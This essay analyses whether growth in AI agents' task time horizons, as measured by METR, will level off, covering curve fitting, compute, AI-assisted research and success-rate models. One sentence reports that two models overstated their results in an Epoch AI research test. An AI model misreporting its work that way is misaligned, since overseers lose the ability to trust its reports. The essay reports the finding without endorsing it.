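A logistic curve needs some reason to flatten, and Ge and colleagues offer one. They divide a model's ability into base ability, which comes mainly from training larger models on more data, and reasoning, which comes from further training to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Their formula for the time horizon is

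h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

where b is base ability, r is reasoning ability (zero for models without it), and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Both b and r follow logistic curves over time. They multiply because reasoning is of no use without a capable base model, and adds more to a strong one than to a weak one.

Fitting the model to METR's data gives an inflection point of 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, growth in base ability was slowing just as reasoning arrived, so the two S-curves together looked like one exponential. The projection stays close to METR's trend until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

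Ge and colleagues prove a result for a simplified version of the model, in which k identical logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints are multiplied together. Long before the first midpoint, the product grows like e^(kx), where x is time, because all k curves are growing. The growth rate then falls by roughly one as each curve passes its midpoint, reaching zero after the last. With two curves, the growth rate would therefore halve once the first had levelled off. METR's data instead show faster growth since 2023, which the fitted model can accommodate because it allows reasoning to rise at its own speed.

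The final plateau is an assumption of the model. Each part has a ceiling and the number of parts is fixed, so their product must level off, and the data can only affect when. The paper acknowledges that progress in the model must stop unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. The authors leave it to others to judge whether there will be one.

They also say that they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts of exponential growth are, not to make a rigorous forecast, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. The paper succeeds in showing this fragility, because it fits a curve to the same data that matches the recent models closely but projects a completely different future. It is much weaker evidence that growth had begun to slow by June 2025, although readers who remember only the date and the two error figures could easily take it that way.

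### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

The fragility is a mathematical property of logistic curves. At any moment, a logistic curve with initial growth rate r and ceiling K grows at the rate

r × (1 − h ÷ K)

A time horizon at one tenth of its ceiling therefore still grows at 90% of its initial rate. At one thousandth, it grows at 99.9%. The table converts those rates into doubling times, starting from the 207 days in Kwa and colleagues' paper:

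| Horizon as a share of its ceiling | Growth compared with the initial rate | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 99.9% | 207 days |
| 1/100 | 99% | 209 days |
| 1/10 | 90% | 230 days |
| 1/4 | 75% | 276 days |
| 1/2 | 50% | 414 days |

METR's 95% confidence interval for that doubling time was 166 to 240 days, which includes all of the first three rows. For an agent with a 3-hour horizon, the measurements could not have distinguished a ceiling of 30 hours, which is less than a working week, from one of 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. Most of the disagreement about what AI will do to professional work falls between those two ceilings.

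The interval is probably a little too narrow, because METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in those times widens the intervals around individual horizons by 14%. The doubling time may also be biased if stronger experts timed the harder tasks, because those tasks would then be longer than METR's figures indicate. Testing this would require more data from METR.

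There is little warning when a ceiling comes within reach. A logistic curve goes from a tenth of its ceiling to half of it in about 3.2 of its initial doubling times. That is around 22 months if the initial doubling time is 207 days, and under a year at the more recent pace of 3.6 months. On the 207-day curve, the doubling time at a tenth of the ceiling is still only 230 days, so a trend that looks normal could be less than two years from the point where its proportional growth rate has halved.

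### How the curves did on later models

The paper's text does not give the ceiling of the simple logistic curve, but readers can estimate it because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, lists METR's estimates from that summer as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. At the inflection on 6 June, the curve must have been at roughly 100 minutes, so its ceiling is a little over three hours.

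METR had already measured a model above that before the paper came out. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models. The estimate was weak evidence by itself because the top of its confidence interval was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data.

Claude Opus 4.6 was a much harder test of the ceiling. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval starting at 5.3 hours. By then METR had added tasks to its collection, which also raised the estimates for older models. GPT-5's rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to the 3 hours that Lee gives. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts it at about four and a half hours, still below the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview then reached about 16 hours, more than three times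 the adjusted ceiling.

The two-wave model held up longer because its predictions roughly matched METR's trend until July 2026. Its ceiling can also be estimated, though more roughly. METR's original trend, extended from o3, reaches 6 to 7 hours in early June 2026. The model places reasoning halfway up its curve at that date, so further gains from reasoning can at most double the horizon. If base ability had nearly levelled off by then, the ceiling would be around 12 to 15 hours. Mythos Preview was already at or above that level, though METR's measurements are unreliable in that range.

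The November 2026 update from Kinniment and colleagues was the first proper test of what happened after July. Newsroom America reported that it showed continued exponential improvement on tasks that a computer can check, but weaker results on tasks that need judgement. Faisal, citing The Information, gives GPT-6 Astra a time horizon of about a work week and puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. Extending the trend from o3's 92 minutes in April 2025 to the date of the update gives about 11 hours at the original doubling time of 207 days and about 34 hours at 131 days. A work week is about 40 hours, so GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is slightly above even the faster projection.

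The longer tasks were added at the same time as the new models, and human time may relate to difficulty differently in these tasks, so the 3.6 months should be treated as a rough figure. A change to the tasks had already accounted for part of the apparent speed-up in January. But only a very large distortion could hide a plateau. ErnestScribbler estimated that a systematic error in human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move METR's earlier horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dividing 40 hours by 2.3 gives about 17 hours, which is still above both ceilings.

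Both curves' predictions failed within a year, which shows that the bend of June 2025 came from the fitting method. This doesn't prove that the trend will stay straight forever, because a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours would have passed the same tests.

### Testing for acceleration

Checking an old curve against a few later models is a small-scale form of cross-validation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this systematically for four measures of progress: METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems. For METR's data, the researchers first fit each candidate curve to the models released up to January 2024, used it to predict the scores of models from the following months, and recorded the errors. They then added the next model and repeated the process.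 Their main score was the average error over the next six months, because a curve that predicts only a week ahead is of little use.

The tests compared eight candidate curves, from a straight line, which means steady exponential growth on METR's logarithmic scale, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. On three of the four measures, there was strong evidence that progress had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023. The best predictor across those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

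On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and gives it no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the exercise could not have selected a plateau like the ones in Ge and colleagues' paper. Most of the curves can only run straight or curve upwards, but the pair of lines and the line with one possible break could both have shown a slowdown. The winning pair of lines showed a speed-up, which is evidence against a slowdown before April 2026. It is weaker evidence about tasks outside programming and mathematics, where a computer often can't check the answer and developers find it harder to train models to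 succeed.

Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues both find that reasoning models changed the pace of progress in late 2024, but they disagree about what that means for the future. Data up to April 2026 could not have settled the disagreement, because Ge and colleagues' model puts the fastest rise in reasoning in June 2026.

### Deciding in advance what would count as a bend

Anyone can find a bend in noisy data by choosing where to look after seeing the data. Time horizons are especially vulnerable to this because METR revises them. In March 2026, for example, it corrected a fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. A fair test of the trend requires writing down its conditions before the next results come in.

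It helps to know how large the signal would be. The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours and assumes a doubling time of 3.6 months for as long as the ceiling is far away:

| Ceiling | Horizon after 12 months | Horizon after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 403 hours | 4,064 hours |
| 40,000 hours | 400 hours | 3,692 hours |
| 400 hours | 211 hours | 367 hours |
| 100 hours | 87 hours | 99 hours |

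A ceiling at 100 hours would be obvious within a year. A ceiling at 400 hours, or ten working weeks, would cut the first year's growth in the horizon from tenfold to about fivefold. That difference, less than a factor of two, would be hard to detect, since the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone was more than twelve times the lower end. By the second year, the 400-hour ceiling would be unmistakable. A ceiling of 40,000 hours, about twenty years of one person's work, would not show up in either year, but it would hardly limit what an agent could do in an ordinary job.

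A reasonable rule would call the trend bent only if all of these hold:

1. METR or another tester has run all the models in the comparison on the same tasks, and the best agent still fails at least half of the longest ones.
2. The best time horizon has grown less than threefold in twelve months, over at least three record-setting models.
3. Ability scores like Nguyen and Fithian's have slowed over the same period, and so has at least one index built from other tests.

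The threefold limit is low enough that a return to the pace METR first reported would not count as levelling off. At that pace, the horizon doubles every seven months, growing 3.3-fold in a year and about 35-fold in three years, which is slower than now but far from a plateau. Growth below the limit should count as levelling off only if growth is clearly slower again the following year, because a ceiling would keep lengthening the doubling time, unlike a one-time change of pace. Analysts who prefer to compare curves can repeat Epoch AI's procedure and include a logistic curve fitted to the logarithm of the horizon.

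The rule is deliberately slow and would miss the first year of a ceiling at 400 hours. A looser limit would catch the ceiling sooner but give more false alarms. The rule detects no bend in the data up to November 2026. Between June 2025, when Ge and colleagues' curve turned, and May 2026, the best measured horizon rose nearly tenfold, from about 100 minutes to about 16 hours.

Getting hard enough tasks will be the most difficult requirement to meet. If the present pace lasts another year, METR will need tasks that take a person ten weeks or more. Paying one expert to attempt a 400-hour task would cost about $57,000 at the $143.61 an hour used in Kwa and colleagues' cost comparison. The expert might also fail, as experts did in about half of their attempts at the longer tasks in the original collection.

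## Looking for causes that could stop the growth

The best way to predict when a trend will end is to know what drives it. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the essayist Scott Alexander uses the example of an epidemic. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it can forecast when its growth will end before it starts to slow. At least four things drive AI capability: computing power, more efficient algorithms, training on tasks that a computer can check, and AI's help with AI research. These partly depend on one another, so a shortage of one can slow the rest.

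### Computing power

With more chips, a developer can train larger models, run more experiments and let agents work longer on each task. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This growth slowed while METR's time horizons grew faster than before, so chip production alone can't explain the trend in time horizons.

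Money is the most obvious limit. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and producing chips much faster would require dramatic economic changes. Even the present pace, 2.5-fold growth in computing power a year, will become expensive. If each dollar buys 40% more computing power every year, spending must still rise about 1.8-fold a year, from $1 trillion to nearly $6 trillion after three years.

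Customers may pay for some of that. Benjamin Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold early in 2026. The leading developers could also take chips from other users, since Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to uses other than frontier models. Even if the world's total stopped growing, a developer with a tenth of the chips could in principle keep growing its stock 2.5-fold a year for another two and a half years by outbidding everyone else.

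### More efficient algorithms

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders have typically overestimated the figure. But Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

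The sixfold figure is uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind such estimates can change them by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the gain may come from better training data, or from a few changes that help only in large models. One example, from Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers tried it in 2019 mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, and its value became clear only as models grew. If many improvements are like this, algorithmic progress will slow when the growth in computing power does.

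A rough calculation shows how much that matters. Computing power growing 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improving sixfold give 15-fold growth in what researchers call effective compute. Suppose the time horizon's doubling time, now about 3.6 months, depends only on how fast the logarithm of effective compute grows:

| What happens | Growth in effective compute per year | Doubling time of the horizon |
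|---|---|---|
| Both drivers continue | 15-fold | 3.6 months |
| Computing power stops growing, algorithms continue | 6-fold | 5.4 months |
| Computing power stops growing and algorithms improve at half the pace | 2.4-fold | 10.9 months |

World chip sales are only a stand-in for the compute one developer uses, so the figures in months are rough. But even in the last row, the horizon more than doubles every year. A plateau would require algorithmic progress to nearly stop as well, perhaps because researchers had found most of the easy improvements.

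### Training on tasks that a computer can check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Programming and mathematics suit this method because software tests and proof checkers can score the attempts. Agents remain weaker on tasks where feedback is slow or unclear. Reinforcement learning produced the reasoning models that sped up progress from late 2024.

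That speed-up may have been a one-time gain. Reinforcement learning at first used so little of the total computing power that developers could give it ten times as much without buying many more chips. In early 2026, some forecasters expected such increases to end in 2026 or 2027, after which the horizon would again double every seven months.

In a hypothetical example, reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a developer's training compute and grows tenfold a year, while the total grows threefold. Its share is about 3% after one year, 11% after two and 37% after three. A fourth year of tenfold growth would require more than the total, so from then on reinforcement learning compute could grow only about as fast as the total. If the horizon grew in proportion to reinforcement learning compute, its doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about 7.5.

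The prediction has done poorly so far. Between Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in November 2026, the best horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 40, doubling about every four months. Doubling every seven months would have brought it to about 16 hours, which Claude Mythos Preview had already reached in the spring. A slowdown that began in the middle of 2026 is harder to exclude. It would have led to about 28 hours, and nobody could reliably tell that from 40 because METR's confidence intervals are wide and it changed its tasks in November. The version of the prediction that puts the slowdown in 2027 remains untested.

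Developers could also run short of suitable training tasks. If an attempt at a 40-hour task uses 40 times as much computing power as an attempt at a one-hour task, the same budget allows a fortieth as many attempts, and each may give the model only one pass-or-fail result to learn from. Someone also has to write the long tasks and devise a reliable way to score them. Outsiders can't easily check how close this limit is, because developers rarely publish how much they spend on reinforcement learning or how many tasks they have left.

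### AI that helps to build AI

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and internal surveys. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

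Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. METR also notes that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

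The philosopher Toby Ord offers another interpretation, reported by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in its account of the study. Mythos Preview came from a much bigger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for the jump, Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* likewise suggests that the jump may have been temporary. METR replies that it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says a single jump at Mythos fits the public models reasonably well, but not once Anthropic's newer internal models are included. Those models make a lasting change more likely, though a year of data is too little to be sure.

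METR's best guess is that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now try far more ideas. Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development by August, up from almost nothing in January.

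Employees' impressions of their own productivity are a poor guide to the pace of research. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Anthropic had also reported merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, Kwa (2026), the lead author of METR's original time-horizon paper, calculated from this increase that researchers were more than twice as productive, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, though others at METR disagreed.

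Productive researchers still need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour, whether by people or AI, and C is the computing power available for research and development. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power that goes into training, which leaves open how much went into experiments. The table shows how the two inputs combine:

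| Increase in research labour | Progress with the same R&D compute | Progress if R&D compute rises equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.5 times as fast | 2 times as fast |
| 4-fold | 2.1 times as fast | 4 times as fast |
| 12-fold | 3.9 times as fast | 12 times as fast |

Doubling the pace of progress would take about a 3.5-fold increase in AI labour alone, or a twofold increase in both AI labour and R&D compute. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its R&D compute in proportion to AI's help, because faster researchers have more experiments worth running. Counting that expansion separately reduces AI's share of the speed-up from METR's 80% to under half. A simple calculation gives 80% of 55%, or 44%.

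Dividing the credit between AI and extra computing power is partly a matter of definition, since Anthropic might not have bought the computing power without AI to use it. Tadepalli's argument matters more for how long the speed-up can last. If the speed-up needs ever more chips for experiments, a shortage of money for chips would slow AI-assisted research too. Greenblatt's formula sets no hard limit, since ten times the labour with no new chips still makes progress 3.5 times as fast. But a formula fitted to modest changes may fail for large ones, because with enough AI researchers and too few chips, most ideas would have to wait to be tested.

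Dependence on human ideas could be another limit. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether models can invent one.

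This fits METR's findings better than it might seem to. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely by itself. Models can speed up research a great deal by carrying out people's ideas, but the work left to people limits the gain. If AI did half of a researcher's work instantly and left the other half unchanged, the researcher would be only twice as fast. For a much larger speedup, AI would also have to choose what to try, which is roughly what Epoch AI tested. Two models failing one task is weak evidence that AI can't learn to do this, especially when Claude's share of the research at Anthropic rose so quickly within a year.

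METR looked for limits in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months. It has low confidence in this finding because its view changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, saying it could help competitors go faster. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement and cannot check whether a limit is 13 months or ten years away. That judgement is somewhat more credible because METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely before it saw the data.

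### A default for trends that nobody understands

Alexander suggests that people who distrust all such models should expect a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Counting from 2019, AI has improved rapidly for seven years, so this rule predicts about seven more. Alexander gives a 22% chance that the trend will end within two years.

The number comes from assuming that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend is t years old, the chance that it ends within the next s years is

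s ÷ (t + s)

If the present is a random moment in the trend's life, a trend that has lasted seven years has a 2 ÷ 9, or 22%, chance of ending within the next two. It ends that soon only if it is already in the last two-ninths of its life, and a random moment falls there 22% of the time. Under this assumption, the median time remaining is seven years. The mean is infinite because the formula leaves a small chance that the trend lasts extremely long.

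The answer depends heavily on when the trend began:

| Starting point | Age in late 2026 | Chance of a change within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks' breakthrough in image recognition, 2012 | 14 years | 13% |
| GPT-2 and the start of METR's chart, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| First reasoning model, September 2024 | 2.2 years | 48% |
| Anthropic's speed-up, October 2025 | 1 year | 67% |

Alexander's wording supports a late starting date, because the rule is meant to count from the last time the trend changed shape, and progress sped up in 2024. But the next change could also be an acceleration, so the 48% covers both a slowdown and a further speed-up. The chance of a plateau must therefore be lower than 48%.

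Applying the rule to earlier years isn't a strong test either. In 2021, when the trend was two years old, the rule gave a 50% chance that it would end by 2023. The chance of the trend lasting from 2021 to 2026 was 2 in 7, or 29%, so its survival isn't surprising and does little to confirm the rule. A proper test would need many trends chosen without regard to their outcomes. Alexander's examples include solar power, where official forecasters kept predicting a levelling-off that didn't happen, and the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped.

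The rule is still useful against a forecaster who predicts a plateau without giving a cause. It is less useful when forecasters know something about what drives the growth. If an aircraft had flown for seven hours and had fuel for one more, an engineer who could see the fuel level would not predict another seven. AI forecasters know roughly how much chips cost and far less about how many algorithmic improvements remain, so their knowledge is somewhere between the engineer's and complete ignorance.

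### How forecasts have fared

People who did offer forecasts have mostly been too cautious. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but still predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

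On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By early March, after METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6, that forecast looked much too conservative, and Cotra raised it to over 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of 40 hours, or one work week, is above the first median but well below the second. At 3.6 months per doubling, getting from 40 hours to 100 takes almost five months, so the revised forecast will probably turn out too high. The comparison is imperfect because Cotra was forecasting results on tasks like METR's older ones.

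Cotra also gave a reason growth might speed up instead of levelling off. A month-long project splits into parts more easily than a one-hour task does, so agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might handle projects of almost any size by dividing the work among themselves. Cotra doubts this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

A record of underestimation is good evidence that forecasters have been too cautious, and a reason to discount predictions of a slowdown that rest on intuition. It is weaker evidence about when growth will end. The forecasts that Todd scored covered the same 18 months and largely the same few companies, so dozens of misses in the same direction are much weaker evidence than dozens of independent errors would be. Forecasters who were right to expect a ceiling but expected it too early would also have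 the same poor record until the ceiling arrived. Forecasters also adjust, as Greenblatt did after expecting AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 and then, after METR's study, calling that seriously wrong. Adding a correction for past caution to forecasts like Greenblatt's new ones risks correcting for the same error twice.

Growth will probably continue for the next two years, though this is less certain for 2028 than for 2027. METR looked for bottlenecks only 12 months ahead, and spending on chips would become much harder to sustain towards the end of the two years. A shortage of money alone would more likely lengthen the doubling time to between five and eleven months than stop growth.

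## Reading the trend at the success rate a professional needs

If growth continues for two more years, agents' 50% horizons will become very long. But an employer who needs 98% success needs to know the horizon at that rate, and METR publishes none above 80%. METR's fitted curve gives a horizon for any success rate, but at 98% or 99% the estimate depends heavily on assumptions that hardly matter at 50%.

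### From 50% to 99%

Under METR's formula, the odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), equal (h ÷ t)^β, where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. Solving for t gives the length of task at which an agent succeeds with probability p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50%, the bracket equals 1, so t equals h. At 80% the bracket is 1/4, and at 99% it is 1/99. A slope below 1, which is usual for recent models, reduces t further.

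METR's data file, which Metavert tabulates, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12.0 hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a slope of 0.59 and a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds. On the sales-tax return where a failure costs $5,000, an unchecked agent has to succeed more than 94.1% of the time to be worth using. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate falls to that level at tasks of about 7 minutes, and an accountant who charges $200 for the return presumably spends longer on it.

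### A constant chance of failure

There is a simpler curve with a much longer 99% horizon. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains, however far it has already got. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the 50% horizon becomes a half-life. An agent that succeeds on half of 12-hour tasks succeeds on a quarter of 24-hour tasks. The horizon at success rate p is

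t = h × log₂(1/p)

The idea is that a long task is a chain of steps, and one failed step ruins the whole task. This also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily finish a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance of completing Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the constant-failure model gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, 33 times as long as METR's curve gives. But it also predicts an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, while METR estimates 70 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval that ends at 170 minutes. The 50% horizon is uncertain too. If it were 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the predicted 80% horizon would be 1.7 hours, which is within METR's interval. So Opus 4.6 alone doesn't refute Ord. The results across models are stronger evidence against a constant chance of failure,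 which would make every agent's 50% horizon 3.1 times its 80% horizon. For the six recent models that Metavert lists, it is between 4.3 and 10.3 times as long.

Ord noticed in 2025 that people didn't fit the model either. METR's human experts had a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, so the model predicts that they would succeed on fewer than 1% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. This may be because people are better than agents at noticing and correcting their earlier mistakes. It could also come from pooling people of different ability, since the most able would account for most of the successes on the longest tasks.

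### Letting the chance of failure change

Hamilton (2026) tried a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which engineers and medical researchers use to study how long things survive. It adds one parameter, k, to Ord's model:

t = h × (log₂(1/p))^(1/k)

The chance of failure per minute stays constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model tested. The best models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans had a value of about 0.37. Larger models failed less often overall, but their k was no closer to the human value.

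This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the constant rate in February 2026. It did not settle which curve to use in its place. The Weibull fitted better than METR's logistic curve for seven of the language models and worse for the other seven. The table shows what each curve implies for Claude Opus 4.6, with the logistic and the Weibull both passing through 12 hours and 70 minutes:

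| Success rate | Constant chance of failure | METR's logistic curve | Weibull curve (k = 0.49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 70 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 18 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 95% | 53 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 98% | 21 minutes | 1 minute | 30 seconds |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 19 seconds | 7 seconds |

Ord gives a much larger gap between the two curves, with the Weibull's 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the logistic's. Hamilton finds a tenfold gap at 99.9%. The size of the gap evidently depends on which models one uses and how one fits the curves. This is another reason to agree with Ord that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

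A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce a k below 1 even when the chance of failure is constant within every task, so a k below 1 doesn't show that an agent becomes more dependable as it gets deeper into a task. Suppose an agent faces two kinds of task in equal numbers, with a half-life of 1 hour on one and 16 hours on the other. It succeeds on 45% of all four-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate would then predict 20% success at eight hours, but the real figure is 36%, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easier kind.

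Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. Any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant chance of failure, or even from tasks in which that chance rises as the task goes on. Repeated runs can help tell these cases apart. If the chance of failure is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, so the curve for two successes should be the ordinary curve shifted by one doubling of task length. For the leading models in METR's data, Zhao found a typical shift of only about half a doubling, which means that doubling a task's length lowered the success rate more than requiring a second success did.

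That suggests that mistakes build up, or that the difficulty of tasks for AI grows faster than the time they take people. The evidence is not firm, because in METR's newer data it loses statistical significance once the analysis includes only tasks that people timed. But none of Zhao's main tests showed clear evidence that the chance of failure falls as a task goes on. An employer therefore shouldn't assume that an agent which has worked smoothly for an hour has become less likely to fail. Finding out which kinds of task the agent is good at would help more.

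The human figures support this too. With a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and a k of 0.37, the Weibull curve puts the human experts' 99% horizon at less than a tenth of a second. People can still do professional work because they specialise, whereas METR's tasks range over several fields. A 99% horizon over mixed tasks is a stricter requirement than 99% success at one job, so an agent could meet the professional standard for some hour-long jobs while its 99% horizon was still a few minutes.

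### Turning horizons into dates

Suppose that an agent has to complete eight-hour tasks 99% of the time, and that progress moves the whole success curve towards longer tasks without changing its shape. Every horizon then doubles at the same pace, and the date depends only on how many doublings remain. The table counts from the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, at METR's doubling time for recent models and at the slower pace of its original paper:

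| Curve | Doublings needed | Date at 131 days per doubling | Date at 207 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant chance of failure | 5.5 | Early 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| Logistic | 10.6 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Weibull | 12.0 | Mid-2030 | Late 2032 |

With the doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026, the date given by the logistic curve moves forward to spring 2029. The choice of curve affects the date about as much as the choice of doubling time, although people argue far more about doubling times.

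If the logistic curve for Claude Opus 4.6 shifted without changing slope until it gave 99% success on eight-hour tasks, its 50% horizon would be about 18,000 hours, or nine years of full-time work. Such an agent would have an even chance of completing a nine-year project by itself but would still fail one in every hundred one-day tasks. This is possible, but the slope would more likely change along the way, because it is hard to imagine an agent that can keep a nine-year project on course without having become very good at catching small mistakes.

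### What a changing slope does

The slopes of recent models already differ enough to scramble their order. These horizons are from Metavert's table, and the last two columns follow from METR's formula:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.77 | 46 seconds |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.83 | 1.4 minutes |
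| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.59 | 19 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.96 | 3.1 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.75 | 45 seconds |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.80 | 3.4 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.6 has the second-longest horizon at 50% and the shortest at 99%. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the implied 99% horizon fell by more than half. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in the same month as Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon about half as long and a 99% horizon ten times as long.

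Claude Opus 4.6 probably wasn't really so much worse at short tasks. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) explains that its curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the top and the bottom separately. If a model solves more of the very long tasks, the curve gets flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model does no worse on any task. The distortion is greater at higher success rates.

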